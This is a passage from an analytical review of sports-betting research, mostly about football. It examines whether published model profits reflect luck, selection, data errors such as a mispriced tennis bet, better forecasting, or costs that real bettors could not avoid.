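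Profits were also smaller in larger samples. In a plot of win rates against sample size, the strategies form a funnel centred on 50%, and those tested on the most bets are unprofitable. Fewer results fall within one standard error of zero than chance would produce. Unremarkable results seem to be missing, as they would be if researchers did not write them up or journals did not publish them.

Several reported profits disappeared when researchers tested other data. Betting on home underdogs in the National Football League (NFL) was significantly profitable between 1973 and 1987 by the standard for a single test, but in later periods home underdogs beat the spread less than half the time. Vergin and Sosik reported profits from backing home teams in NFL play-off games. Gandar, Zuber and Lamb repeated the test on other NFL seasons and a large sample of NBA games and did not find the pattern.

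Chance alone does not explain the 7%. Over 500 bets, a strategy no better than a coin toss would show a significant profit less than one time in a hundred, because it has to beat a win rate of 52.4%, not just 50%. Either researchers searched until they found profits, or some of the profits were real for a while. The later failures fit both explanations, since bookmakers can correct an error once somebody has published it.

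This evidence applies to football only by analogy. None of the 628 strategies involves betting on association football, and Vandenbruaene and colleagues deliberately left out strategies based on statistical models of the game. The odds also differ, because every point-spread bet has roughly an even chance of winning, while football models often back outsiders. The arithmetic of multiple tests still applies to football, and researchers there are probably also reluctant to publish failures, but the share of false profits may differ.

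A hurdle of three standard errors can also exclude strategies with a real advantage. At odds of 3.0, a strategy with a true profit of 5% would need 7,200 bets for its expected return to reach the hurdle, or about 19 Premier League seasons at one bet per match. Most football studies are much shorter, so a real advantage of that size would usually miss the hurdle. Missing it leaves a profit unproven but does not show that the odds were right.

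### Efficient markets that look inefficient

Nobody knows for certain whether a bias found in real betting data is genuine, but in a simulated market with correct odds, any bias a test finds is due to chance. *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?* (Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to find out how often an efficient football betting market would look inefficient, and compared the result with 14 seasons of real matches.

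They concluded that statistically significant biases in single seasons are likely even in a fully efficient market. For example, if a researcher tests one bias in one league each season at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 seasons is 51%. With five leagues there are 70 tests, so three or four false alarms are expected, and the chance of at least one is 97%. Most studies test several biases, which raises these figures.

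The real matches are from the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. An early version of the work, *Short and long-term biases in European football pre-game betting markets* (Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher, 2020), covers 25,564 matches from 2005–06 to 2018–19. It uses the average odds for each match, from a mean of 42 bookmakers. It tests whether home advantage, a club's popularity or a recent promotion helps to predict winning bets once the odds are known, measuring popularity by the difference in attendance between the two clubs.

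Many of the biases came from a few seasons. In the Premier League, home teams won more often than the odds implied over the whole period, but the effect was significant in only three seasons (2005–06, 2009–10 and 2010–11). After that it fluctuated around zero. Popular clubs in England beat their odds in three consecutive seasons ending in 2011–12, but not reliably before or since. A researcher who studied only those three seasons would have found a significant bias and could not have known that it would not last.

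The table gives the returns from equal stakes on six simple strategies over all 14 seasons.

| Strategy | England | France | Germany | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back every home team | −1.7% | −6.1% | −4.7% | −6.3% | −3.2% |
| Back home teams against promoted teams | +4.4% | −7.1% | −9.8% | −4.4% | −2.0% |
| Back away teams against promoted teams | −9.1% | −9.3% | +0.5% | −1.3% | −5.0% |
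| Back promoted teams at home | −3.6% | −11.4% | −13.5% | −11.8% | −11.8% |
| Back promoted teams away | −21.7% | −16.7% | +6.3% | −20.4% | −2.1% |
| Back the club with much higher attendances | +2.6% | −1.6% | +0.5% | +4.0% | −2.8% |

Six of the 30 returns are positive, and no strategy made money in all five countries. The largest profit, 6.3% on promoted teams playing away in Germany, comes from about 526 bets. If the odds averaged 5.0, its standard error is nearly 9 percentage points, so luck could easily explain it. The same strategy lost more than 16% in England, France and Italy. Perhaps German bookmakers and bettors misjudge promoted teams in a way that others do not, but a search through 30 returns also tends to find a strategy that works in one country out of five by chance.

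Returns in single seasons were much more extreme. Backing promoted teams away from home in England earned 56% in 2010–11, lost 4% the next season and lost 46% the season after. Across the four strategies that involve promoted teams, about a third of the season returns (91 of 280) were profits. That is about as many as chance would produce, since a bettor who loses 7% on average and places 50 bets a season at odds of 3.0 would finish ahead in 36% of seasons.

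In August 2020, Winkelmann and colleagues wrote that most biases were short-lived but that some strategies had been profitable over the full period. Four months later, their revised version, *Betting Market Inefficiencies in European Football* (Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher, 2020), included a simulation to estimate how many inefficient periods would appear in an efficient market, which the returns alone could not show. They found that the observed number "barely exceeds" that estimate. The published article concludes that biases were neither persistent nor systematic across leagues.

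The same simulations also showed that small samples can make a biased market look efficient. A strategy with a true profit of 5% that places 380 bets a season at odds of 3.0 has only about a 17% chance of showing a significant profit in any one season, even on a one-sided test. A real advantage would therefore also appear in some seasons and not in others, so a lack of persistence in season-by-season tests is weaker evidence against it than it first seems. The returns over all 14 seasons are more informative, and most of them are losses.

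These strategies are simple rules rather than goals models, so they cannot show that a particular model's profit was luck. But they are closer evidence than the American strategies because they cover the same sport, leagues and often seasons as the modelling studies.

### One wrong price

Selection can also pick out errors in the data. Betting models select bets whose odds seem too high, so a typing error that inflates the odds looks like a bargain. A tennis study shows how much one such error can distort the results.

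Ramirez, Reade and Singleton (2023), in *Betting on a buzz*, compared how many people viewed a player's Wikipedia page the day before a match with the usual number over the previous year. They found that bookmakers underrated players attracting unusual interest. They estimated the effect using women's matches from 2015 to 2018, then simulated bets on matches from January 2019 to February 2020, sizing the stakes with the Kelly formula. At Bet365's odds, two versions of the strategy returned 17.3% and 28.8%. The first version lost 6.4% at average odds and earned 3.1% at the best odds.

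This design avoided the most obvious kind of selection, because the test matches came after those used to fit the model. Ramirez and colleagues also published their data and code, so others could check the result.

Clegg and Cartlidge (2023), in *Not feeling the buzz*, reproduced the figures and traced the profit to a single bet, on Polona Hercog's match against Misaki Doi at the Miami Open on 22 March 2019. The data gave Bet365's odds on Hercog as 5.50, but the average odds were 1.85 and the highest from any bookmaker, including Bet365, were 2.10, so the 5.50 was almost certainly a mistake.

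The Kelly formula made the error much worse. The model gave Hercog about an even chance of winning, so at odds of 5.50 the formula called for a stake of 39% of the betting budget. Hercog won, and in the version of the strategy that returned 28.8%, this bet accounted for about 8% of the money staked and earned more than the strategy's entire profit. With equal stakes, it would have added less than two percentage points to the return.

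| Strategy at Bet365's odds | Bets | Published return | Return without the Hercog bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and rankings | 312 | 17.3% | −7.4% |
| Page views only | 276 | 28.8% | −6.3% |
| Page views only, moderately balanced matches | 363 | 20.1% | −3.4% |
| Page views only, closely balanced matches | 263 | 29.4% | 12.4% |

(The third row's corrected figure also includes 21 bets that a rounding error had left out of the original.)

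One strategy, betting on closely balanced matches in which the average odds gave each player between a 40% and a 60% chance of winning, still earned 12.4%. Clegg and Cartlidge applied Wunderlich and Memmert's method and found that only 0.2% of 100,000 random strategies did as well. Ramirez and colleagues had reported eight versions of their strategy. A Bonferroni adjustment multiplies the 0.2% by eight to give 1.6%, which is still significant. On the data to February 2020, a careful researcher could reasonably have concluded that the profit was real.

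Clegg and Cartlidge then extended the test to August 2023 and found no further profit for a bettor who started using the strategy in 2020. Over the new period, the estimated effect of page views on the errors in the odds fell from 0.009 to 0.001, too small to distinguish from zero. Bookmakers may have learned to take account of public interest, or the original effect may have been due to chance, even though it passed a demanding test. The new matches do not show which explanation is right.

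Many football studies also take their odds from a free public archive. Studies that use the best odds are the most exposed to errors, because the highest recorded price is the most likely to be a mistake. Average odds are safer because one wrong price of 5.50 among 40 bookmakers quoting 1.85 raises the average by only about 0.09. Clegg and Cartlidge removed matches on which one bookmaker's odds exceeded the supposed maximum, or on which the maximum was implausibly far above the average. Football researchers could easily run the same checks.

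### Three replies

One answer to these objections is to publish forecasts before the matches, as Constantinou and colleagues did, so that nobody can use later results or change the model after seeing how it performed. This does not reduce luck, however, and a bettor with no skill would have matched the better of their two returns, 8.3% on 575 bets, about one time in ten. They also reported 16 thresholds for each of two betting rules, so they could still choose which return to emphasise. Ten seasons of forecasts published this way, with one fixed betting rule, would be far more convincing, because at odds of 3.0 a return of 8.3% on 5,750 bets would be more than four standard errors above zero.

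Another reply is that profits appear in several leagues. This can be strong evidence, because each league provides new matches. A strategy with no skill that bets at average odds on 380 matches in a league has about a 24% chance of a profit. If it does this in four leagues, it has about a 0.3% chance of a profit in all of them. Egidi and colleagues reported "expected profits" in four leagues, but these may not be actual winnings. Profits at seven bookmakers also don't count as seven successes. Winkelmann and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.95 between different bookmakers' odds on the same result, so a winning bet pays nearly the same at each firm.

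Testing more leagues also gives more chances to find a profit by luck. Constantinou and Fenton examined 14 leagues over seven seasons, or 98 league-seasons. For any one bias tested at the 5% level, about five of these would show a significant result by luck. A profit is convincing only if the same rule produces it in most of the leagues. In the 14-season comparison, only one of the six rules, backing the club with much higher attendances, did so. It made money in three of the five leagues, but its average return over all five was only about 0.5%.

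The remaining argument against chance is that Boshnakov and colleagues reported a bootstrap interval above zero for their Weibull model. The bootstrap does not correct for selection, because it resamples only the bets the researcher has already chosen. Suppose somebody tries 20 independent rules with no real advantage, each on 500 bets at fair odds of 3.0, and keeps the best. Although its true return is zero, that rule will on average show a profit of about 12%, with a 90% bootstrap interval from about 1% to 22%.

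This objection has less force against Boshnakov and colleagues than against most others, because they chose their one threshold using matches outside the test. With equal stakes, the Weibull model's 612 bets returned 23.4%. If the odds averaged about 3.0, that return is about four standard errors above zero. A break-even strategy would do as well about once in 30,000 attempts, which is too rare for any realistic number of unpublished failures to explain the result.

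Luck and selection are therefore poor explanations for the most impressive profit in the football literature. Either the average odds were badly wrong in those matches, or the data or the calculation contains a mistake like the one Clegg and Cartlidge found in tennis. Constantinou's 13-season test, in which more than 3,000 bets at average odds lost 6.4%, makes large, widespread errors in the odds hard to believe, but it used a different model and so cannot settle the question. Running the Weibull model unchanged on the seasons since 2016 would be a much better test.

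## The case that a profit does not prove better forecasts

Even a profit too large for luck to explain does not show that the bettor forecasts football better than the bookmaker. Egidi and colleagues point out that "beating the bookmakers" can mean either producing better probabilities or earning money. They reported positive returns in four leagues where their model's probabilities were less accurate than a set derived from the odds.

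### Choosing which prices to take

A bookmaker has to offer odds on every result, while the bettor sees those odds before deciding which result, if any, to back. Hubáček and Šír (2020) call this the market taker's advantage in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*. The bettor only needs to judge correctly whether the probability implied by the bookmaker's odds is too high or too low, which is possible even if the bettor's own estimate is inaccurate.

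Suppose two equally good tennis players meet, so each has a 50% chance of winning. One forecaster gives player A a 58% chance and another gives A 42%, so both are wrong by 8 points. If the first forecaster sets odds without a margin, they are 1.72 on A and 2.38 on B. The second forecaster backs B and earns 19% on average, because 0.5 × 2.38 is 1.19. If they swap roles, the odds on A are 2.38, and the first forecaster earns the same 19% by backing A. Wunderlich calls this the profitability paradox, in which each model can profit from the other's errors.

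A bettor can profit even with much worse forecasts than the bookmaker's. Suppose A's true probability is 50%, the bookmaker gives it 55% and the bettor gives it 35%, an error three times as large. The bettor backs B at odds of 2.22 and earns 11% on average. With an overround of 5%, the odds on B fall to 2.12 and the average profit to 5.8%. The table shows how other bettors would do with this overround, at odds of 1.73 on A and 2.12 on B.

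| Bettor's probability for A | Error | Bet | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 15 points | B | +5.8% |
| 52% | 2 points | B | +5.8% |
| 54% | 4 points | None | 0 |
| 60% | 10 points | A | −13.4% |

The bettor at 60% is closer to the truth than the one at 35% but loses heavily. If the bookmaker takes no margin, a bettor backs the wrong player only when the bookmaker's estimate lies between the true probability and the bettor's estimate. Hubáček and Šír show how much this favours the bettor by supposing that all three probabilities are random numbers. The bookmaker's estimate is then in the middle one time in three, so the bettor backs the right player two times in three, although neither the bettor nor the bookmaker has any information.

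No real bookmaker's odds are as bad as random ones. With random odds, anyone could profit without a model by always backing the player with the longer odds. A bookmaker and a modeller rely on much the same facts, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

### How similar the errors are

Wunderlich and Memmert simulated betting by generating true probabilities, adding errors of chosen sizes and correlation to the bookmaker's and the bettor's estimates, and calculating the bettor's returns. The returns fell as the errors became more correlated. They rose when both sides' errors grew, because a less accurate bookmaker offers more mispriced bets to exploit. When the two were equally accurate, almost all the returns were positive, so a bettor can profit without forecasting better than the bookmaker. With everything else equal, a more accurate bettor still earned more.

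The next table shows the effect of correlation in a simpler calculation. Both outcomes of each event have a true probability of 50%, and the bookmaker takes no margin. The standard deviation of the errors is 3 percentage points for the bookmaker and 6 for the bettor. The bettor backs whichever side looks underpriced.

| Correlation between errors | Bets on the side that really is underpriced | Average return |
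|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | +5.2% |
| 0 | 65% | +2.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | +0.4% |
| 0.9 | 26% | −2.9% |

(A random bettor would also earn 0.4% here, because an error in the odds adds slightly more to one side's payout than it takes from the other's.)

The bettor does better than random if the correlation between the bettor's errors and the bookmaker's is below the ratio of the bookmaker's typical error to the bettor's, which is 0.5 here. A worse model therefore needs errors that are less correlated with the bookmaker's. An overround of 5% would turn the 2.5% gain into a loss of 2.4%. To make a profit, the bettor would then have to bet only on events where the two estimates differed by more than about 8 points.

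Hubáček and Šír proved that no model, not even one that always gives the true probability, can earn more than one whose errors are perfectly negatively correlated with the market's. They assumed that the bettor's and the market's estimates are both right on average, that there is no margin and that the bettor uses equal stakes. In this extreme case, the true probability always lies between the two estimates, so every bet is on the underpriced side. For errors that are merely unrelated, they rely on diagrams and on examples like those above. They also accept that the result can fail if the bettor's estimates are biased.

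The proof shows what is possible, but its assumptions do not fit football odds well. If a bookmaker's estimates scattered evenly around the true probabilities, some teams would be priced as extreme outsiders only by mistake. Outsiders would then win more often than their odds implied, and backing them would be profitable. In real markets, however, bets on outsiders lose the most money on average.

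### A test on basketball odds

Hubáček and Šír also tested the idea on real odds from the National Basketball Association (NBA). They trained a neural network on players' statistics and changed its training objective to penalise estimates close to the bookmaker's. They predicted 9,093 games from 2006 to 2014, training each time only on earlier seasons. The table gives results for networks without the odds as an input. Besides equal stakes, they tried stakes that maximise the expected profit relative to its standard deviation.

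| Weight of the penalty | Winners predicted correctly | Return with equal stakes | Return with risk-adjusted stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | +0.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | +1.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | +1.1% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

Every network was less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, whose favourites won 69% of the games. At weights up to 0.8, the penalty made the forecasts worse but improved the returns from equal stakes. This is good evidence that profit can rise while accuracy falls.

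The evidence for an actual profit is weaker. Equal stakes, the only kind the proof covers, lost money at every setting. Hubáček and Šír describe the gains from the other staking rule as statistically significant, but they calculated the standard errors from ten runs over the same games, so the errors leave out luck in the games' results. That luck would typically move the return by at least a percentage point. The largest gain, 1.7%, also came from the best of several settings.

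### When the stakes require a better model

A bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount and reinvests the winnings does need better forecasts than the bookmaker, at least when there is no margin. Hubáček and Šír show that the long-run growth rate of the bettor's money is then

growth = D(truth, bookmaker) − D(truth, bettor)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a set of forecast probabilities is from the true ones. If the two forecasters are equally wrong, the growth rate is zero.

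In the tennis example with estimates of 58% and 42%, the Kelly formula gives a stake of 28% of the bettor's money, twice the correct 14%. Each unit staked still earns 19% on average, but with stakes this large, the losses cancel out the growth. A bettor using half the Kelly stake would grow their money by about 1.3% per bet. The bettor who estimates 35% when the bookmaker estimates 55% would stake 36% and typically lose about 4% of their money per bet.

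This result does not make the Kelly profits in the football literature evidence of better forecasts. Boshnakov, Kharrat and McHale, for example, did not reinvest their winnings, so an inferior model could have made money under their betting rule.

### Better forecasts that lose money

An accurate model can also be unprofitable. *Wages of wins* (2017), a study of three American sports competitions, found that models with very similar accuracy had very different betting returns. Returns differ because they depend on which winners a model gets right. A bettor who picks 70 winners out of 100 at odds of 1.35 loses 5.5%, but one who picks 45 at odds of 2.40 earns 8%.

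Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams (2020), in *Betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines*, compared a bivariate Poisson model with the average odds of 51 bookmakers. They re-estimated the model before each round of the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons, using the previous year's matches. They compared the forecasts of exact scores with an encompassing test, which checks whether one forecaster's probabilities help to predict the other's errors. The model's probabilities were strongly related to the errors in the odds, with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 8.77. When they tested whether the odds helped to predict the model's errors, the t-statistic was 1.80, well below the 3.8 they required in so large a sample. They therefore concluded, as mentioned earlier, that the model forecast scores better. Reade, Singleton and Brown (2020), in *Evaluating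 Strange Forecasts*, reached the same conclusion with the same kind of model and the same seasons.

Betting on the model's most likely score in every match nevertheless lost money.

| Bet chosen with the model | 2016–17 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | −10.8% | −25.8% |
| Most likely score, given the most likely result | −5.2% | −26.6% |

The overround on exact scores was about 12%, so random bets would lose about 11%. Suppose a score has a true probability of 10%, the model gives it 9.9% and the odds imply 9.5% after removing the overround. The actual odds are then about 9.40, and a bet loses 6% on average even though the model is almost exactly right.

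The size of the losses means little, because at odds of about 8, luck typically moves a season's return by 13 percentage points. The betting rule also did not use the model's main advantage. It picked the most likely score in each match, whatever the odds, rather than the score with the highest value ratio. Reade and colleagues acknowledge that looking for value might do better.

The model may also not have been the better forecaster. Because of the favourite-longshot bias in exact-score odds, any forecast that rates 1–1 as more likely than 4–4 would help to predict the errors in the odds, even one with no information about the two teams. When Reade and colleagues regressed the actual scores on each set of forecasts separately, the odds explained 6.3% of the variation and the model 5.2%. This kind of regression corrects any consistent exaggeration in a forecast, so the odds seem to have been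 the better guide after that correction.

The odds were clearly more accurate than the model on match results. They explained 17.3% of the variation in home wins and 22.1% in away wins, compared with 11.7% and 14.3% for the model. But the model still made some money betting on match results. At the best odds, its two versions returned 12.7% and −3.4% in 2016–17, then −0.2% and 4.8% the next season. Backing every home team without a model would have earned 9.8% over the two seasons, so the gains are little evidence of the model's ability.

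Shams (2025), in *Accuracy Without Profit*, tested three machine-learning methods on Premier League matches from 2000 to 2021. The methods' forecasts differed from the odds to a statistically significant degree, but betting on them produced no consistent profit. Forecasts that differ from the odds can be more or less accurate than the odds, so the difference alone does not show that these forecasts were better.

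### What a lasting profit implies

The average profit on a bet depends only on the true probability and the odds. The bettor's estimate only determines which bets they place. A lasting profit therefore means that the odds on the selected bets were too long by more than the margin. *The profit-bias identity in sports betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) states this condition formally for bets with two sides. If the profit also covers the bettor's other costs, it is evidence against economic efficiency, even if the model is crude.

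A betting profit is not evidence that the odds are poor forecasts overall. A bettor who finds 300 bad prices among 10,000 can make money even if the other 9,700 are the best estimates anyone has. Wunderlich concludes that profitable strategies are no reason to doubt the accuracy of betting odds, and finds that pre-match odds contain more information about a team's strength than its results do.

The odds may also differ from the bookmaker's own forecast. In the example with a true probability of 50%, suppose the bookmaker knows the truth but still prices A as a 55% favourite, because 80% of the money will be on A anyway. With a 5% overround, the bookmaker keeps 9.6% of all stakes on average, twice the usual 4.8%, while a bettor who backs B earns 5.8%. Dmochowski calls prices at which both can profit a "Goldilocks Zone". The bettor has beaten the price, but the bookmaker's forecast was perfect.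 (In 1,139 baseball games, Dmochowski found that the public did favour favourites but detected no matching distortion in the prices.)

A strategy can even start from the assumption that bookmakers forecast better than anyone else. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) uses the consensus of many bookmakers as its estimate of the true probability, and bets when a single firm's odds are much longer than that probability implies. A profit would show that some firms' odds were wrong, and it would depend on the market consensus being right on average.

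In *Systematic Positive Expected Returns in the UK Fixed Odds Betting Market* (2013), Buraimo, Peel and Simmons used probabilities published by the Fink Tank, a newspaper's statistical forecasting service, to bet on home wins with a positive expected return at ten bookmakers. The bets made money in every season from 2006–07 to 2011–12, which the paper appropriately presented as evidence against semi-strong efficiency. A break-even bettor would have six profitable seasons in a row about one time in 64. But in two of those seasons, Premier League home teams won significantly more often than the odds implied, so part of the profit may have come from backing home teams rather than from the forecasts.

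Other researchers claim more than their profits support. Hubáček and Šír say that Koopman and Lit's football study, a horse racing study and a tennis study all confuse profitability with accuracy. Reade and colleagues do something similar. They find that the model forecast scores better and call this consistent with earlier football studies, but those studies had compared models with bookmakers through betting returns.

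They also make the reverse mistake when they interpret their finding that exact-score odds are biased. Because the bias doesn't yield a betting profit, they conclude that they have no evidence the market is inefficient. They have no evidence of economic inefficiency, but the bias is evidence of statistical inefficiency.

### Testing for added information

Researchers can avoid both mistakes by testing whether the model's probabilities help to predict results once the odds are known. They usually put the model's probability and the probability implied by the odds into one regression. If the model's weight is zero, the odds already contain all the useful information in the model. If the weight is positive, the model adds information, even if its forecasts alone are less accurate than those implied by the odds.

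Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 2.10 on 900 home teams, which imply a probability of about 45%, and 45% of them win.

| Model's home probability | Matches | Home teams that win | Model's error | Error in the odds | Return on the home bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 300 | 49% | 5 points | 4 points | +2.9% |
| 38% | 600 | 43% | 5 points | 2 points | −9.7% |

The model is less accurate than the odds in both groups, but teams it rates highly win more often than other teams at the same odds. Each extra percentage point in the model's probability corresponds to about 0.4 points in the true probability. A bettor who backs only the 300 teams makes a profit. If the home teams had won 45% of the matches in both groups, the model would have added no information to the odds, and the bets chosen with it would have lost as much as the rest.

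This test also needs much less data than a betting record, because it uses every match, not only those with a bet. If the percentages in the table are the true ones, the difference between the two groups would be two standard errors from zero after about 1,200 matches, and the betting profit only after nearly 16,000.

A model can add information and still not make a profit. If the bookmaker cut the odds in the example to 2.00, the model would be as informative as before, but the 300 bets would lose 2%. Selection can also bias the test, as it can a betting record, so researchers need to run the test on new matches.

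## The case that the profits cannot be collected

A simulated bet always goes through, because the researcher uses the recorded odds and assumes that a bookmaker accepted the full stake. A real bettor has to find a bookmaker that still offers those odds, get it to accept the stake, and pay any costs that the odds leave out. A model that has information that the odds don't reflect could therefore show a profit in a published test and earn little or nothing in practice.

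### Costs on top of the odds

The overround is usually the largest cost, but recorded odds include it, so a simulation that uses real odds already accounts for it. It varies by league and firm. Constantinou and Fenton calculated that the overround in average odds on the Premier League fell from 9.5% in 2005–06 to 6.1% in 2011–12, while in England's fifth tier it fell only from 11.5% to 9.4%. In 2011–12, the overround on Premier League matches was 5.5% at bet365 and 10.1% at Interwetten. If the two firms agreed on the probabilities, a strategy that broke even at bet365 would lose about 4% at Interwetten.

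British bettors in the 1990s also paid tax. Until October 2001, the government charged bookmakers a duty on every stake, at 7.75% until March 1996 and 6.75% after that (official *Historical UK Betting and Gaming duty rates*). Bookmakers passed this on to customers and added a further charge. In an example from The Independent's *Tote to accept single football bets*, a £10 bet on Liverpool at decimal odds of 1.50 cost £10.90 and returned £15 if Liverpool won, so the effective odds were 1.38. The 2001 reform moved the tax from customers' stakes or winnings to bookmakers' gross profits, meaning stakes minus winnings (National Audit Office, *HM Customs and Excise gambling duties*).

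With a 9% charge on the stake, a bet makes money only if its value ratio exceeds 1.09. The charge would have turned the profits that Asimakopoulos and Goddard found at the start and end of two seasons before the reform into losses. Their 8% gain becomes a loss of 1%, and their gains of 3.1% and 1.5% become losses of 5% and 7%. The charge would not necessarily have affected Rue and Salvesen's profits, because Intertops was based in Antigua.

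Customers in British betting shops could not place most of the bets that researchers simulated. Unless one of the matches was on television, they had to combine at least three matches in one bet, which paid only if every prediction was right. The Football League had originally imposed this rule as a condition of bookmakers' licences, to deter match-fixing. The Independent reported that the rule collapsed in 2001, when the Tote, a British betting operator, began to accept single bets on Premier League matches that were not on television.

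The odds of a treble are the product of the three separate odds, so the value ratios multiply too. Suppose a model finds one bet with a value ratio of 1.10, and the bettor completes the treble with two random picks at an overround of 12%. Each random pick has a value ratio of 0.893, so the treble's value ratio is 0.877 and it loses 12% on average.

A treble combining three good bets would have an expected profit of 33% but would rarely win. If each bet has a one-in-three chance, the treble wins one time in 27. The expected profit would reach two standard errors only after about 1,700 such trebles, containing some 5,000 predictions, compared with fewer than 1,000 single bets. The rule therefore made a real advantage much harder to tell from luck.

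Bettors can avoid the bookmaker's margin on a betting exchange, a website where customers bet against one another, but the exchange charges commission. A typical rate is 5% of net winnings, which reduces the return on a winning bet at odds of 2.10 to 2.045 times the stake. The table shows how these costs affect a bet at odds of 2.10 with an expected profit of 10%.

| Obstacle | Expected return |
|---|---|
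| None | +10.0% |
| Exchange commission of 5% on winnings | +7.1% |
| Odds fall to 2.00 before the bettor can act | +4.8% |
| Betting tax of 9% on the stake | +0.9% |
| Treble with two random picks | −12.3% |
| Treble with two random picks, plus tax | −19.5% |

Online bettors no longer face the old tax or the treble rule, but they need an account with each firm. Gross and Rebeggiani count the time and expense of opening and funding an account as a cost of switching bookmakers. A bettor whose strategy relies on the best odds needs dozens of accounts, with money in each.

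### Average, best and closing odds

A researcher also has to decide which of many recorded prices the bettor would have got. Suppose the home team in a Sunday match has a true 47% chance of winning, and its odds shorten between Friday and kick-off.

| Odds on the home team | Price | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Best odds on Friday | 2.20 | +3.4% |
| Average odds on Friday | 2.10 | −1.3% |
| Best closing odds | 2.08 | −2.2% |
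| Average closing odds | 2.00 | −6.0% |

All four rows use the same model, match and bet. Over 1,000 one-unit bets, the expected result varies from a gain of 34 units to a loss of 60, a range as large as most of the effects the modelling studies report.

Average odds are the most cautious choice on any given day, because a bettor with a few accounts can usually find a slightly better price. Calculating profits at the best odds assumes an account with every firm in the archive, which had 25 to 60 firms per match in Constantinou and Fenton's study. Some firms accept customers from only one country, so there may have been no bettor who could use them all.

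Closing odds are a harder test for a forecasting model because they reflect the latest news. Most studies have instead used free online archives that collect odds at a fixed point in the week. Gross and Rebeggiani wanted a more rigorous test of efficiency, so they obtained the closing odds of 14 online bookmakers from Sportradar, a sports data company. But bettors cannot quite match closing odds, because bookmakers stop taking bets shortly before the match.

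The best odds in an archive may have lasted only minutes, been open only to small stakes, or been recorded wrongly, like the odds of 5.50 on Polona Hercog. Recorded arbitrage opportunities are a reason to suspect such problems, because if bettors could collect the profits freely, their money should soon have driven the odds back into line. In one of Constantinou and Fenton's examples, the best odds of 2.22, 3.45 and 4.00 guarantee a profit of £1.01 on a total stake of £100. They found that the potential profit from arbitrage had doubled by the last two seasons of their data.

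To collect that £1.01, the bettor must place three bets with three firms before any of the odds change. If the away odds drop from 4.00 to 3.70 after the bettor has backed the home win and the draw, covering the away win turns the gain into a loss of £1.03. A single bet at the best odds is easier to place, but it also depends on those odds being available.

A test can also show a false profit if the model uses team news that came out after the odds were recorded. Suppose the odds on the home team are 2.10 on Friday. An hour before kick-off, the visitors announce that their best striker is not playing, so the home team's chance of winning rises to 49%, and bookmakers cut the odds to 1.95. A researcher who gives the model the line-ups but uses Friday's odds records an expected profit of 2.9%. A bettor who waited for the line-ups would have to bet at 1.95 and would lose 4.4% on average. The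 test is fair only if the researcher uses odds from after the news came out, or withholds the news from the model.

Before online betting, acting on late news was easier. Gross and Rebeggiani describe an old system in which a panel of compilers met weekly to set odds a week in advance, and later bets did not change them. A bettor who heard about an injury on Saturday morning could therefore still get the old odds. Customers in betting shops were also anonymous, so a bookmaker could not easily recognise a regular winner. Online bookmakers adjust their odds continuously and know every customer's betting history.

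### A strategy that bet real money

Lisandro Kaunitz, Shenjun Zhong and Javier Kreiner placed the bets themselves to test whether a simulated profit could be collected despite these obstacles. Their strategy in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* was to find a bookmaker whose odds were much longer than the average odds of up to 32 bookmakers.

The inverse of the average odds is the "consensus probability", which still includes the bookmakers' margins. They compared it with the results of 479,440 matches in 818 leagues and found that home and away wins happened about three percentage points less often than it implied, at almost every level of probability. A bettor who subtracts about three points therefore has a good estimate of the true chance. To leave room for profit, they subtracted five points and bet only if the best odds exceeded the inverse of the result:

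best odds > 1 / (consensus probability − 0.05)

If the average odds are 2.10, the consensus probability is 47.6%, and the rule requires odds above 2.35. A bet at 2.40 would have an expected profit of about 6% if the true chance is 3.4 percentage points below the consensus. The rule almost never backs an outsider, because a team with average odds of 10.00 would need odds above 20.00 at one firm. The bets it selected had average odds of 2.30.

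They tested the rule in four stages, with stakes of $50.

| Test | Dates | Bets | Bets won | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation at closing odds | January 2005 to June 2015 | 56,435 | 44.4% | +3.5% |
| Simulation at minute-by-minute odds | September 2015 to February 2016 | 6,994 | 47.6% | +9.9% |
| Paper trading (bets checked but not placed) | March to April 2016 | 407 | 44.5% | +5.5% |
| Real money | April to September 2016 | 265 | 47.2% | +7.2% (published as 8.5%) |

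The ten-year profit of $98,865 is far too large to be luck. Random bets at the best odds lost 3.3% on average, and the strategy's profit was 10.8 standard deviations above that average. The researchers chose a five-point margin after comparing margins from one to ten points, apparently on the same matches, but choosing among ten settings cannot produce a gap that big.

After adjustment for the bookmakers' margin, the consensus odds implied that the strategy's bets would win 45.9% of the time, but they won 44.4%. Over 56,435 bets, that difference is about seven standard errors. If the consensus had been right, the return would have been about 7%, twice the actual figure. The consensus therefore seems to overstate how good a bet is when one firm's odds differ from all the others, either because that firm is partly right or because some of the outlying odds are recording errors.

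The second simulation used odds collected continuously on 31,074 matches and let the program bet at any time from five hours to one hour before kick-off. The program found a bet in 23% of the matches, compared with 12% at closing odds. The strategy earned 9.9%, while random bets at the best odds roughly broke even. Outlying odds probably appear and disappear within those hours, so a program that checks continuously can find prices that are gone by kick-off, but these short-lived prices are the hardest for a person to use.

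During paper trading, someone checked each recommended bet on the bookmaker's website and found that about 30% of the odds had already changed. The researchers reran the simulation with a random 30% of the bets removed, and it remained profitable. But odds do not disappear at random, and if the most generous ones go first, the remaining bets are worse than a random sample. The paper-trading profit of 5.5% is more informative because it counts only odds that were still available.

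The researchers then bet real money for five months and made $957.50. They reported a return of 8.5%, but that profit on 265 bets of $50 is a return of 7.2%, which fits better with their figure of 6.2% for paper trading and real betting combined. At odds of about 2.30, luck would typically move the return on 265 bets by seven percentage points, so a break-even bettor would do as well about one time in seven. With the paper trades included, random betting would have matched the profit one time in 11. The real bets agree with the simulations, but there were too few of them to confirm the simulated results.

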